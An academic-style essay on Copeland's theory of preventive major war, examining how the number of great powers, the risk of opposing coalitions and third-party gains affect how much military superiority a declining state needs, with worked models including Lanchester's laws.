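# Third-party gains and the decision for war among several great powers

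## The declining state's choice and the number of great powers

A preventive war is one that a state starts now for fear of having to fight, or give way, later from a weaker position. Most theorists have studied preventive war between great powers, meaning states strong enough to put up a serious fight against any other state in the system. The political scientist Dale Copeland developed a general theory of it in a 1996 article and then in his book *The Origins of Major War* (2000). In his theory, how strong a declining great power must be before it can sensibly attack depends on the number of other great powers. If there is only one, the declining state may do well to attack when the two are merely equal, but equality is not enough if there are several.

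Decline here always means relative decline. A state's relative power is its strength measured against that of others, as a ratio or as a share of the total, so a state can add to its forces every year and still decline. If one army grows from 100 divisions to 110 while its neighbour's grows from 50 to 90, a lead of two to one shrinks to about six to five. Realist scholars, including Copeland, take such changes seriously because no government stands above states to protect them, a condition they call anarchy. Neorealism is the version of realism that puts the structure of the whole system before the character of single states. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Kenneth Waltz (1988) explained that too little strength may invite an attack, while too much may lead other states to arm and pool their efforts.

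Neorealists classify international systems by their number of great powers. A bipolar system has two, as in the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a multipolar system has three or more, as in Europe before 1914. Great powers are not always easy to count. *Assumption Testing*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concludes that it is still unsettled whether the world is becoming multipolar, bipolar between the United States and China, or something else.

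Copeland's claims depend on the definition of a major war as an all-out war that involves all the great powers and could eliminate one or more of them. The two world wars qualify, but many wars between great powers do not. Great power wars of any kind have also become rare. Jack Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, put the average over the past five centuries at one per decade, but found only three in the twentieth century and arguably none after 1945. The wars that did occur grew much deadlier. Any theory of major war therefore rests on a handful of cases, spread over very different centuries.

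### Better now than later

Preventive war is easy to confuse with pre-emptive war. Leaders launch a pre-emptive attack to strike first when they believe an assault is imminent, though they would rather have no war. Leaders who choose preventive war want a war soon because they expect a worse one later, and the danger they fear may be years away. They need not fire the first shot, as Levy points out in *Preventive War*. On the reading he follows, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, to shift the blame. Their generals were confident that they could beat Russia on its own for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer beat Russia and France together.

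A declining state may choose a certain war now over an uncertain one later because it expects a worse settlement if it waits. Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preventive War* describes the choice as one between a destructive but advantageous war today and a disadvantageous peace tomorrow that avoids the destruction. As an invented example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and a war would destroy 10 of value for each side. Today the declining state has a 70% chance of winning, so war is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to it. In ten years its chance will be 40%. Its rival could then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and would accept no settlement worth less, so the declining state could keep at most 50 in peace. War now is therefore worth more to it, even though fighting destroys 20 that the two could have shared.

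The general rule behind the example is short. Even the best settlement available later is worse than war now if

(fall in the chance of victory) × (value of the stake) > (both sides' costs of war added together).

In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the right side is 20. Had the chance of victory dropped only to 55%, the left side would be 15 and the best later settlement would be worth 65, so peace would be possible. A small shift in power, or the prospect of a very costly war, should therefore keep the declining state from attacking.

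The rival wants to avoid this war, which would bring it only 30 − 10 = 20. It could promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep the promise, and nobody can force it to. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and it is why two states may fail to avoid a war that both see as wasteful.

By the same numbers, a rising state should be patient, since it can have 20 by fighting today or at least 50 by waiting. Copeland uses this point against hegemonic stability theory, a rival school associated with A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin. In that theory, the challenger tends to attack as it draws level with the leading state, in order to win the status and rewards that the old order denies it. Copeland sees "no logical reason" for this, since by waiting the challenger could get the same things, prestige as well as security, more easily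 and with smaller losses. The objection seems right, but it assumes that the rising state expects others to leave it alone while it grows. If its leaders come to expect an attack, they may prefer to strike first. Levy lists whether rising states consider doing so among the questions that historians of preventive war have mostly neglected.

Leaders act on this reasoning less often than the arithmetic might suggest. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, or later China, from getting nuclear weapons. Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. He considers Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor the clearest case of military action that came almost entirely from a shift in power, but he doubts that Israel would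 have attacked under Shimon Peres instead of Menachem Begin, or if the reactor had been Egyptian. This may be partly because politicians who start a war must answer for it, while those who delay can leave the consequences to their successors. Fear of decline is best seen as a motive that works together with others, above all an existing quarrel.

The arithmetic above also includes only two states, so it leaves out any others that might join the war or be waiting to deal with the winner.

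### What Copeland adds

In his dynamic differentials theory, Copeland looks at both the size of the gap, or differential, in military power between great powers and its expected trend. He assumes that states seek security, act rationally and can never be sure what others will want in the future. Under these assumptions, the state most likely to start a major war is the one that leads in military power but is declining.

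The size of the military lead a declining state needs depends on the number of great powers. In a bipolar system, Copeland argues, the declining state can attack when it is only roughly equal to its rival, and "sometimes even if it is second-ranked". It has one opponent to beat, and no third state is large enough to rescue that opponent or to profit much from the fight. In a multipolar system, major war is likely only if the declining state has what Copeland calls a significant level of military superiority. Wikisum's notes on Copeland, which graduate students compiled, quote a fuller wording of the hypothesis, which requires "marked military superiority versus the other great powers taken individually".

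Copeland requires the attacker to have a clear lead over each of the other great powers individually, not over all of them together, which is a far higher bar that almost no state in modern history has cleared. His model case is Germany in 1914. He draws on estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke, two scholars close to the school he criticises, that put Germany well ahead of any other single power and almost level with Britain, Russia and France combined.

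He gives two reasons for the higher bar. In a multipolar system, other great powers may form a coalition against the attacker, forcing it to fight several at once. Even if no coalition forms, a long war against one rival weakens the attacker relative to the great powers that stayed out and kept their strength.

Levy's summary of the theory gives a different version of the first reason, that a declining state in a multipolar system can more easily find allies to deter the rising power later and so has less need of a war. The two versions are compatible, but a hostile coalition increases the harm the declining state would suffer from war now, whereas allies make waiting less dangerous. A declining state that others distrust could face the coalition and never get the allies, and it would then have little to gain from either fighting or waiting.

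Copeland's claim contradicts what had become the common neorealist view, that two great powers make a safer world than several. Waltz defends that view mainly by arguing that when there are only two, each knows who threatens it and who will have to respond. Neither depends much on its allies, either. The United States could refuse to back Britain and France over Suez in 1956 at little risk to itself, whereas Germany in 1914 had to follow Austria-Hungary or end up alone in the middle of Europe. When there are several great powers, leaders misjudge who will fight. Waltz considers such miscalculation worse than the overreaction to which two rivals are prone, which at worst wastes money on arms or leads to limited wars. Copeland answers that the number of great powers cannot explain why a system that has been bipolar for decades passes from peace to war when it does, and that Sparta and Athens,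 Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs all went to war as near equals. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Copeland describes what leaders would do if they judged correctly, while Waltz argues that leaders in multipolar systems judge badly. Waltz repeated this argument in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), writing that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate. If he is right, some declining states will attack without the superiority that Copeland thinks they need, because their leaders wrongly expect the other powers not to unite against them.

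Systems with three great powers may also differ too much from systems with five to be grouped together. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of three-power systems, compares the age of Alexander the Great's successors with two periods of division in China, and finds such systems more prone to devastating wars than either bipolar systems or larger multipolar ones. Three ancient cases are limited evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that each additional great power makes an attack less attractive.

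### What the condition covers

Copeland's requirement applies to starting a major war. A state that does not meet it has other ways to resist decline. The Wikisum notes list the options he considers, which range from reassuring the rival to doing nothing, containing it, provoking a crisis and going to war. The hypothesis they quote also covers crises that raise the risk of accidental major war, but it does not cover a limited strike that leaves the other great powers with little reason to fight. Levy thinks limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke force when the rival is about to cross a military threshold, and his clearest example is the nuclear threshold. Israel's strike in 1981 and its attack on a Syrian facility in 2007 both fit. An attacker planning such a strike has to consider whether the target will retaliate and how soon it can rebuild. If it can rebuild within a few years,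 the strike may not be worth the risk.

Nuclear weapons complicate the question of how much military superiority a declining state needs before it will start a war. Although Waltz thought bipolar systems were more stable, he gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for the long peace after 1945. He put the probability of major war between nuclear states close to zero, because an attacker cannot sensibly move unless it is sure of success. On that view, even a marked lead in conventional forces gives a declining state no usable opening against a rival that could still retaliate. Copeland still applies his theory to the Cold War, where he finds that the state foreseeing its own decline set off dangerous crises rather than major war.

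Copeland argues that superiority alone does not give a state a reason to attack, and that the probability of major war also rises with how deep and how inevitable its coming decline looks. He therefore separates military power from economic power and from potential power, by which he means the people, land and resources that a state has not yet turned into output. A state whose army is slipping but whose economy is larger than its rival's can spend more on arms, which may stop its decline. A state with the best army but a smaller economy cannot count on that, and its future looks worse still if its rival also has many more people and much more land. In this theory, the most dangerous great power is one that is militarily strong today but lacks the economic and potential power to stay strong.

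Levy likewise proposes that a large shift in power gives more reason to fight than a small one, and a permanent shift more than a temporary one. In the mid-1930s, British leaders expected the shift in power from German rearmament to be temporary. Levy, drawing on work with Norrin Ripsman, treats that expectation as the critical factor in their decision to appease Germany instead of fighting it.

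## The risk of an opposing coalition

Copeland's first reason for requiring marked military superiority in a multipolar system is the danger of an opposing coalition. This reason depends on four assumptions. The other great powers must see the attack as a threat to themselves, and they must be able to join forces before the attacker has won. Together they must be stronger than the attacker, and the attacker must foresee all of this. If any of these assumptions fails, a state without a large military lead might attack a rival and get away with it.

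Scholars call the reaction of the other powers "balancing". Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own forces, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. Once a war has begun, alliances matter more, because governments can agree on one in days but may need years to raise and equip a larger army.

### Half of all resources

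In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose use a formal model to work out how much strength an attacker needs. Each state has a stock of resources, and allies combine theirs. The larger side always wins, and the winners divide the losers' resources. Fighting destroys nothing. A state with more than half of all resources can therefore defeat all the others combined. The others can stop any state with less than half, provided that enough of them unite.

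Suppose there are five great powers with 100 units of strength each. Each is far short of the half of the total it would need, and any three can beat the other two. If one grows while the rest stay at 100, it has more than half the total only when it exceeds 400 units, over four times the strength of each of the others. With three great powers, it would need to be more than twice as strong as each of the others, and with two, any lead is enough. On this measure, each additional great power raises the threshold by that power's full strength.

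Copeland's condition is much weaker than this. A state with 150 units has a clear lead over each of four rivals with 100, but it holds only 27% of the total, and any two rivals together are stronger. It can still hope that few of them will fight it. Suppose it attacks one of the four, and each of the three bystanders decides independently whether to help the victim. The table gives the chance that the attacker faces a stronger side.

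| Attacker's strength (others 100 each) | Most opponents it can beat at once | Chance of defeat if each bystander joins with probability 1/3 | Chance of defeat if each joins with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 70% | 96% |
| 250 | 2 | 26% | 74% |
| 350 | 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 450 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

An attacker with 150 does no better here than one with 110, because two opponents together outweigh either. Real wars are less predictable than the model, so a 50% lead would improve the attacker's odds somewhat even against two. But a clear lead over each rival does not seem to be enough against a coalition, and a ratio above two to one would make more sense. By the estimates Copeland uses, Germany in 1914, his model case, meets that standard, so its lead was larger than his stated condition requires.

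The model overstates the strength of most coalitions, because allies often disagree about aims, hold back reserves and attack at different times. If these problems reduced the four powers' combined strength by a fifth, from 400 units to 320, an attacker with 45% of all resources could beat them.

### Which attackers alarm the others

A coalition needs members who feel threatened, and a powerful state does not always threaten others. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared how great powers formed alliances over the last five centuries in the European system and the global maritime system. In Europe they often formed coalitions against a state that might come to dominate the rest, but they did so much less often against the leading sea power. When power at sea was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller, and the great powers formed more and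 larger alliances with the leader than against it.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a frontier, occupy land, remove a government and impose a new order. Sea powers have smaller armies and build their fleets mainly to protect and expand trade. Other states may resent the terms of that trade, but they do not fear for their territory or their constitution. Britain, the standard example, wanted overseas markets, and its main aim on the continent was to stop any other state from controlling too much of it. Continental states also had reasons to side with the leading sea power, which could support them against a neighbour, bring them economic benefits or let them share in a victory.

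Eliminating a great power in a major war has usually taken an army able to occupy it. A declining land power that starts a preventive war is therefore the kind of attacker that has historically brought other powers together. A declining sea power might expect more tolerance, but it should not rely on this too much. Levy and Thompson studied alliances for and against a leading sea power in general. The other powers tolerated Britain's lead partly because Britain was not trying to destroy any of them, and they might have seen its fleet as more of a threat if it had been.

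In a preventive war the target is a rising power, and bystanders may fear its growth as much as the attacker does. Some might be relieved to see it beaten. Early in the twentieth century Britain had reason to worry about Russia's growing strength, particularly in Asia, yet in August 1914 it went to war on Russia's side. A German army marching through Belgium was a nearer danger than what Russia might become in ten years. One case settles little, but it suggests that bystanders may give more weight to an army that is already moving than to a threat that is years away. If so, an attacker would have trouble convincing them that it is dealing with a common problem.

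Bystanders in the formal model do not need to judge intentions. No state will knowingly help another gain more than half of all resources, because that state could then eliminate its helper. Even the attacker's partners therefore have a reason to stop it at some point, however little they care about the victim.

### Combining in time

Even states that agree on the danger may not act on it. The first obstacle is free-riding. Every bystander gains if the others stop the attacker, but only those that fight bear the losses, so each would like to leave the fighting to others. In the table, a victim facing an attacker with 250 units needs the help of two of the three bystanders, so each can hope to be the one that stays out. Against an attacker with 350 units, the victim needs all three, and the attacker wins if any of them stays out. Free-riding should therefore be least of a problem against attackers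 that the others can only just defeat. It should also matter less where there are few great powers, because with only three, the single bystander has no other bystander to rely on. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* fits this, since in all three of its historical cases the two weakest powers showed a strong tendency to ally against the strongest.

Distance slows a coalition down. A power on another continent feels less threatened and takes longer to bring its forces to the fighting. The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917 but had few divisions at the front until 1918. However, the attacker cannot easily reach such a power, which can mobilise in safety and arrive fresh. Distance therefore helps an attacker that can win quickly but is a disadvantage in a long war.

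Old quarrels can also keep bystanders from uniting against an attacker, but the attacker cannot count on this, because its own attack may end those quarrels. In the early twentieth century, Britain's long-running disputes with France and Russia over colonies and Central Asia reassured German officials. Britain then settled its main disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, partly because all three had begun to worry about Germany. The US National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* argues that military alignments between great powers shift, and that they result more from a shared immediate threat than from a lasting common purpose.

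An opposing coalition can take a long time to form. In 1939 the Soviet Union and the Western powers distrusted each other too much to agree on an alliance, and Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead. France had already fallen by the time Germany's invasion of June 1941 put the Soviet Union on the same side as Britain.

An attacker may also try to divide its opponents by allying with one of them. Wang (2025) models a superpower that can fight two weaker parties or ally with one against the other. An ally makes the superpower stronger but leaves it fewer states to rob and less wealth to take, so the more an attacker wants to take, the fewer partners it can have.

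The best way to deal with an opposing coalition may be to win before it forms. Prussia and its German allies destroyed one French army and trapped another within seven weeks of the declaration of war in 1870, and no other great power came to France's aid. Germany's plan in 1914 was to beat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, which was slower to mobilise. That plan failed. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, but it did not win the larger war because Britain fought on and the Soviet Union and the United States were still undefeated.

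These wars differ in their aims. In 1870 Prussia wanted a united Germany and, in the end, two French provinces, so the other powers could accept the result. A quick victory over one state can end such a limited war. In a major war, the attacker has to beat one power after another before the rest can use their full strength against it. It must fight each new opponent with the forces it has left after the last victory.

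### Does superiority deter a coalition or provoke one?

More strength makes an attacker harder to beat but also more frightening. The political scientist Layne describes a debate about US primacy since the early 1990s. Supporters argue that other states cannot realistically hope to balance against the United States because it is so far ahead, and have no reason to because its dominance is benevolent. Critics, following Waltz, argue that in modern history a dominant state seems always to provoke a coalition that defeats it.

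The model of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose suggests that both could be right at different levels of strength. Suppose again that there are five powers, each starting with 100, and that a victor takes over everything the loser had. A first conquest gives the attacker 200, and the three remaining powers have 300 between them. They can wait, as long as they act before a second conquest, which would leave the attacker with 300 against 200 for the other two.

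If the attacker instead starts with 250, the others have to join the victim at once. The four together have 400 and can win, but if they let the first conquest succeed, the attacker will have 350 against their 300. An attacker that starts with 450 can beat all four together, so resisting achieves nothing and they may as well seek terms.

The pressure to unite is therefore strongest against an attacker between two and four times as strong as each of the others. A victor that gains less from its conquests, as most do, would need to start out stronger for its first victory to be decisive.

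This reduces the benefit of superiority. The attacker with 250 units in the table has a 74% risk of defeat if the greater danger it poses raises each bystander's chance of joining from one in three to two in three. That is slightly higher than the 70% risk for an attacker with 150 units that alarms the others less.

The European record fits the lower end of this range. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) finds that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. So the strongest state could often expect to avoid a general coalition unless its lead was very large. This complicates Copeland's argument, because a lead large enough to make a major war worth considering may also unite the other powers against the leader.

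There is much less evidence about the upper end. No state in modern Europe has clearly held more than half of the great powers' combined strength for long, so nobody knows whether its neighbours would have given up. No coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War, and this may have been because it was too strong to oppose or because it was the leading sea power. On Levy and Thompson's account, other states would have had little reason to unite against it even if it had been weaker. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

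### Whether attackers see it coming

A coalition deters only a state that expects it. Since the sixteenth century there have been six well-known bids to dominate Europe, by Charles V, Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany under the Kaiser and then under Hitler. Each led to a war that drew in nearly all the great powers, and each failed. These cases are good evidence that coalitions form against the strongest land power, but poor evidence that attackers allow for this, since all six attackers went ahead. *The Past and Future of War* attributes these bids to hubris, arguing that leaders of states that already rank first want more and start wars in the hope of dominating the rest. If so, calculations of the kind Copeland assumes played little part in these decisions.

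The list contains only states that attacked and omits any that were deterred by the likely coalition, so it overstates how often leaders ignored the risk. Some attackers may also have seen the risk clearly and accepted it because they thought waiting would be worse. Copeland would read the German decision of 1914 this way.

Deterrence does not require a leader to be sure that a coalition will form. In the earlier example, war now was worth 60 to the declining state, against at most 50 from waiting. Suppose now that there are other great powers, and that if they joined the rival, the state's chance of victory would fall from 70% to 20%. War would then be worth only 20 − 10 = 10. If q is the probability that the coalition forms, then attacking is worth

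60 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 60 − 50q.

This is more than 50 only if q is below one in five. A declining state that would attack in a bipolar system should therefore hold back in a multipolar one even if it thinks a coalition unlikely. A much stronger state can accept more risk of facing a coalition. If it would win 90% of the time against its rival alone and 30% against the coalition, and waiting is still worth 50, it can accept a risk of up to one in two.

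The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much the decision to attack depends on the estimate of q. If the true risk is one in two and a leader estimates it at one in ten, the state in the first version will attack when it should not. Leaders who want a war have reasons to choose a low estimate.

### Coalitions outside modern Europe

Most theories of balancing come from European history since about 1500, which may be an unusual period. Waltz had claimed that dominance by one state leads to a new balance in every century we know of. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, tested this claim in eight case studies of other international systems, covering more than 2,000 years. Their results contradicted any theory in which international systems tend towards balance. States held each other in check in some systems, but one state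 came to dominate in others. *Balance of Power in World History*, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), collects such studies, beginning with Assyria between 900 and 600 BCE.

Ancient China shows how balancing can fail. During the Warring States period, several states formed coalitions against Qin, the strongest state, but the coalitions repeatedly fell apart. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another. Qi, the last of them, had stood aside while the others fell, and surrendered with hardly a fight. An attacker needs half of all resources only if its opponents unite, and Qin never had to defeat all six at once.

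Eight case studies are not a random sample, and they differ from modern Europe in ways that could affect the result. News and armies moved slowly, and some of these states knew little about each other. Still, the cases weaken the idea that a coalition will form whenever one is needed. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, by a scholar who had reviewed four books on the subject for *World Politics*, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence in those books. It argues that a case remains for a weaker version, in which the pressures Waltz described are real but do not reliably produce a balance.

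Copeland can accept most of this. His argument requires the leaders of a declining state to think a coalition likely enough to matter, and they can think so even if many coalitions fail. But judging by the studies, they should think a coalition less likely where the other powers are divided, far away, or slow to learn what is happening. A state without marked superiority then has more reason to attack. The risk is highest in systems like Europe's after 1500, where the great powers were close neighbours with large armies and long experience of joining forces against the strongest of them.

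## Losing ground to powers that stay out, and how much superiority makes up for it

Copeland's second reason why a declining state needs marked military superiority to start a war in a multipolar system is third-party gain, the rise in a bystander's relative power when two other states fight. Even if the declining state attacks its rival, faces no coalition and wins, it loses soldiers, weapons and money in the war. The bystanders lose nothing, so it ends up weaker relative to each of them than before.

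### The vultures and the rejoicing third

The idea is much older than Copeland's theory. In a fable sometimes counted among Aesop's, a lion and a boar fight over which of them will drink first from a spring. They notice vultures gathering to eat the loser, and decide they would do better as friends. Copeland similarly expects two rival great powers to be less willing to fight when others are looking on. Unlike the vultures, which are a danger only to the loser, a neighbouring great power can also threaten a winner weakened by the war.

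The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the pattern its usual name, *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices, in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902). When two opponents hold each other in check, a third party can take something that one of them would otherwise have contested. The opponents may also compete for its support, and if they are evenly matched, even a weak third party can set its own terms. One of them may also do it a favour merely to annoy the other. Simmel's broadest example is the buying public, which benefits when sellers compete. He thought that the third party could gain from tension between the two even without an open fight, and that its advantage ends once they unite.

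In Copeland's argument, a state that stays out of a war gains because the fighting weakens states that it may one day have to face. It does not have to seize anything, bargain with anyone or even want the war. It gains more if it also sells arms to both sides or occupies a colony that neither can defend.

### Five equal powers

In a hypothetical system of five great powers, A to E, each has 100 units of military strength. B is growing, and A expects it to reach 150 while the others stay at 100. If A attacks now, destroys B and loses half its own force, then C, D and E, still at 100, will each be twice as strong as A.

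If A had kept the peace, B would have grown to 150, 1.5 times A's size, while C, D and E would still have been A's equals. A has removed the rival it feared, yet it is worse off than if it had accepted its decline. Its share of the great powers' combined strength has fallen from 20% to 14%, whereas peace would have left it with 18%.

If A and B are the only great powers, A loses just as much in the same war, but A ends up with 50 units and no other great power left to take advantage of its losses.

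The result depends on how costly the victory is and how much B would have grown. Suppose A loses a fraction f of its force, and B would have grown by a factor g. After the war, A's strongest rival is 1/(1 − f) times its size. In peace, it would have been g times its size. War therefore leaves A better placed only if

f < 1 − 1/g.

If B would have grown by a fifth, A must lose less than a sixth of its force. The limit rises to a third if B would have grown by half, and to half if B would have doubled. A state can therefore accept heavier losses in victory the steeper the decline it expects. This fits Copeland's claim that states take greater risks when they expect a deeper decline.

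### Spoils against losses

A took nothing from B in this example. Real victors may take over weapons, factories, land and labour, and the part they can turn into strength of their own is their spoils. If A starts with strength a, loses L and gains spoils S, it ends with a − L + S. C's strength has not changed, so A keeps its position relative to C only if

S ≥ L.

A keeps its position relative to the bystanders only if its spoils at least equal its losses, however many bystanders there are. In the example, A would have to get 50 usable units out of B, half of what B had before the war. If a bystander that started level with A adds G units during the war, A needs spoils of at least L + G, where L is A's losses.

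A's share of the total is a more lenient measure, because B's disappearance raises the share of everyone left. If A's losses exceed its spoils by 25 units, it has 75 of the remaining 375 units, or 20%, the same share as before the war. But C, D and E are now each a third stronger than A. A has therefore lost ground if it worries about a war with C alone, but not if it worries about all the others uniting against it, because that coalition would have one fewer member.

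Scholars disagree about whether conquest pays, and so about whether spoils can match losses. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied occupations of industrial societies, including German rule over Western Europe in the Second World War and Soviet rule over Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal. Modern societies have more wealth to take, and an occupier can control them more easily because their people depend on wages, railways and a central administration.

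Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), is much more sceptical about the gains from conquest. He argues that advanced economies depend on knowledge and the free flow of information, which an occupier stifles when it polices a hostile population. Nationalism and cheap weapons also make occupation expensive. He argues that leaders have often overestimated how much conquest would strengthen them.

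Liberman's evidence suggests that the spoils can be large, but the condition S ≥ L is harder to meet than his question implies. The losses are immediate, while the spoils may take years to collect. If B yields 10 usable units a year, A needs five years to make up for a loss of 50 and is weaker than C until then. The fighting also destroys some of what the victor hoped to take, and the defenders may remove or wreck the rest. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved many factories east before German troops could reach them.

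Spoils most easily exceed losses when there is little or no fighting. When Germany occupied the Czech lands without a war in March 1939, it acquired arms factories and tanks, some of which it used against Poland and France. A rival strong enough to make its neighbour fear decline is unlikely to give up so easily.

### How large a lead is "marked"?

Copeland's hypothesis includes no figure for marked superiority. The following illustrative calculation is not Copeland's. It uses a simple model of battle from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester's *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916).

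Lanchester reasoned that with modern firearms every soldier can shoot at any enemy in range, so a side's rate of loss is proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If the two sides have b and r soldiers of equal quality, then

db/dt = −k·r and dr/dt = −k·b,

where k measures how quickly one soldier puts enemies out of action. Dividing one equation by the other gives b·db = r·dr, so b² − r² stays the same throughout the battle. When the weaker side has nobody left, the victor has

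√(b² − r²)

soldiers, counting both sides at their starting strength. This is Lanchester's square law. In one of his examples, 1,000 soldiers fight 500 and lose only about 134. The larger force suffers less because fewer guns are firing at more people, and its advantage grows as the battle goes on.

Under the law, a great power with enough superiority can defeat a rival without falling behind the powers that stay out. Suppose B and the bystanders have 100 units each. If A attacks B with 110 units, it wins with 46 left, less than half the strength of each bystander. With 125 it has 75 left. With 141, or about √2 times B's strength, it has 100 left and is level with each bystander. With 200 it has 173 left. A stronger attacker starts with more and also loses less, with A losing 64 units in the first case and 27 in the last.

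By this measure, A needs a lead of about two-fifths to beat one rival and still match the others. Lanchester similarly described the victor's remaining force as the size of a second enemy army that could then fight the victor on equal terms.

The requirement is higher if A intends to fight the others as well. In another of Lanchester's examples, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 fought in turn, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join up first, their 70,000 soldiers have nearly twice the fighting strength of the single army. MacKay (2005) shows in *Lanchester combat models* that dividing an enemy into N equal forces and fighting them one after another cuts its fighting strength to one Nth. To beat N equal rivals in turn, an attacker therefore needs an army more than √N times the size of each rival's, but to beat them together it needs one more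 than N times the size.

The table gives A's required strength as a multiple of each rival's, assuming that A gains no spoils and has no time to recover between wars.

| Number of great powers | To beat one rival and stay level with each of the others | To beat all rivals in turn | To beat all rivals at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 1 | more than 1 | more than 1 |
| 3 | 1.41 | more than 1.41 | more than 2 |
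| 4 | 1.41 | more than 1.73 | more than 3 |
| 5 | 1.41 | more than 2 | more than 4 |

The last column repeats the earlier result that an attacker needs more than half of all resources to beat everyone together. The 1.41 does not change with the number of bystanders, because A compares itself with each of them separately. Additional great powers increase the superiority an attacker needs only if it has to fight them too. A major war, in Copeland's sense, involves all the great powers, so the last two columns apply to an attacker planning one.

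By the estimates Copeland uses, Germany in 1914 was about three times as strong as the average of Britain, France and Russia. That would be more than enough to beat three equal rivals one at a time, which takes 1.73 times the strength of each, but slightly too little to beat them together. In these terms, Germany's plan to defeat France first and then Russia makes sense.

The column for beating rivals in turn also assumes that the later victims wait to be attacked. *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (Kress, Lin and MacKay, 2018) presents a model, prompted by the war in Syria, in which every side chooses how to divide its fire among the others. In the model, either one side is strong enough to beat all the rest combined, or all of them wear each other down until nothing is left. As soon as one side comes close to dominance, the others have reason to turn their fire on it. The figures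 for fighting in turn are therefore minimums, and would be enough only against slow or badly divided opponents.

The square law sets a stricter condition for attacking than Copeland's view that rough equality can be enough in a bipolar system. In the model, two equal forces destroy each other, so an equal or weaker attacker would need surprise or better troops. Fighting strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the numbers, so a state with 80% of its rival's numbers needs units about 1.6 times as effective to match it. In a multipolar system, a state with the same numbers as each of the others would need units twice as effective to beat one rival and still match each of the rest.

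Staying level with the bystanders is not quite the right test, because the attacker should compare war with the decline it would otherwise suffer. Suppose again that the other great powers start out equal and that only B is growing. If A is a times as strong as each of them and B would grow by a factor g, peace leaves A's strongest rival g/a times its size. War leaves it 1/√(a² − 1) times its size. A is better placed after a war only if

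a > g/√(g² − 1).

If B would grow by a quarter, A needs to be 1.67 times as strong as each rival. If B would grow by half, 1.34 times is enough, and if B would double, 1.15 times. The superiority that makes war worthwhile therefore varies, and in the most dangerous cases, a state that expects to fall far behind might attack with a lead of only 15%. This weakens the condition somewhat but still supports Copeland's main contrast, since any lead would be enough in a bipolar system.

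### When numbers count for less

Lanchester did not think his square law applied to fighting with swords and shields, where each man faces one opponent and the larger side's extra soldiers wait their turn. Each side then loses roughly one soldier for each enemy it kills. If 1,000 men fight 500, they lose about 500 in winning and then meet another 500 on equal terms. The result would be the same if they fought all 1,000 at once. Under this linear law, a side that starts with b soldiers and defeats r has b − r left.

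Under the linear law, A must be twice as strong as B to beat it and still match C. An attacker loses as much strength fighting its rivals in turn as fighting them all at once, so either way it must be two, three or four times as strong as each rival to beat them all in a system of three, four or five great powers. Fighting them separately gains it nothing, except perhaps time to recover between wars.

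Lanchester reached a similar result for guns that fire at an area instead of at individual targets, since more of their shots hit when a larger army occupies the same space. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand combat and to modern indirect fire, such as artillery, and the square law to direct fire. Modern great powers would use both kinds of fire, so they should probably expect a result between the linear and square laws.

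The claim that the order of wars makes no difference applies to the man-against-man version of Lanchester's model. Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, modelled a single army that has to split its unaimed fire among several allies, all of which fire at it. The army needs twice the allies' combined strength against two allies and four times against four. Against four allies of 100 units each, it would need 1,600 units, whereas 400 would be enough to fight them to a draw one at a time. An attacker that has to spread its guns over several fronts would still have good reason to keep its enemies apart.

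The historical evidence does not settle which law to use. Roads to the Great War (2018), a history blog, reports that very few land battles in the data gathered since Lanchester's time followed the square law, and that the linear law seemed to fit a little better, though neither fitted well. Lanchester expected the square law to suit air combat, because a gunner aims at one aircraft at a time. But *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, using data from several air campaigns, finds no square law there either.

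MacKay is not surprised that the model fits land battles poorly. It assumes constant, blind slaughter, in which nobody is likely to keep careful records, and battles with good records are more likely to be strings of small engagements. He also describes a more general formula in which the victor keeps (a^α − b^α)^(1/α). With α = 2 this is the square law, and with α = 1 the linear law. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies that α is about 0.7. At that value, A would need to be 2.7 times as strong as B to end up as strong as C, and more than seven times as strong as each rival to beat four of them in turn, though four times would be enough to beat them together.

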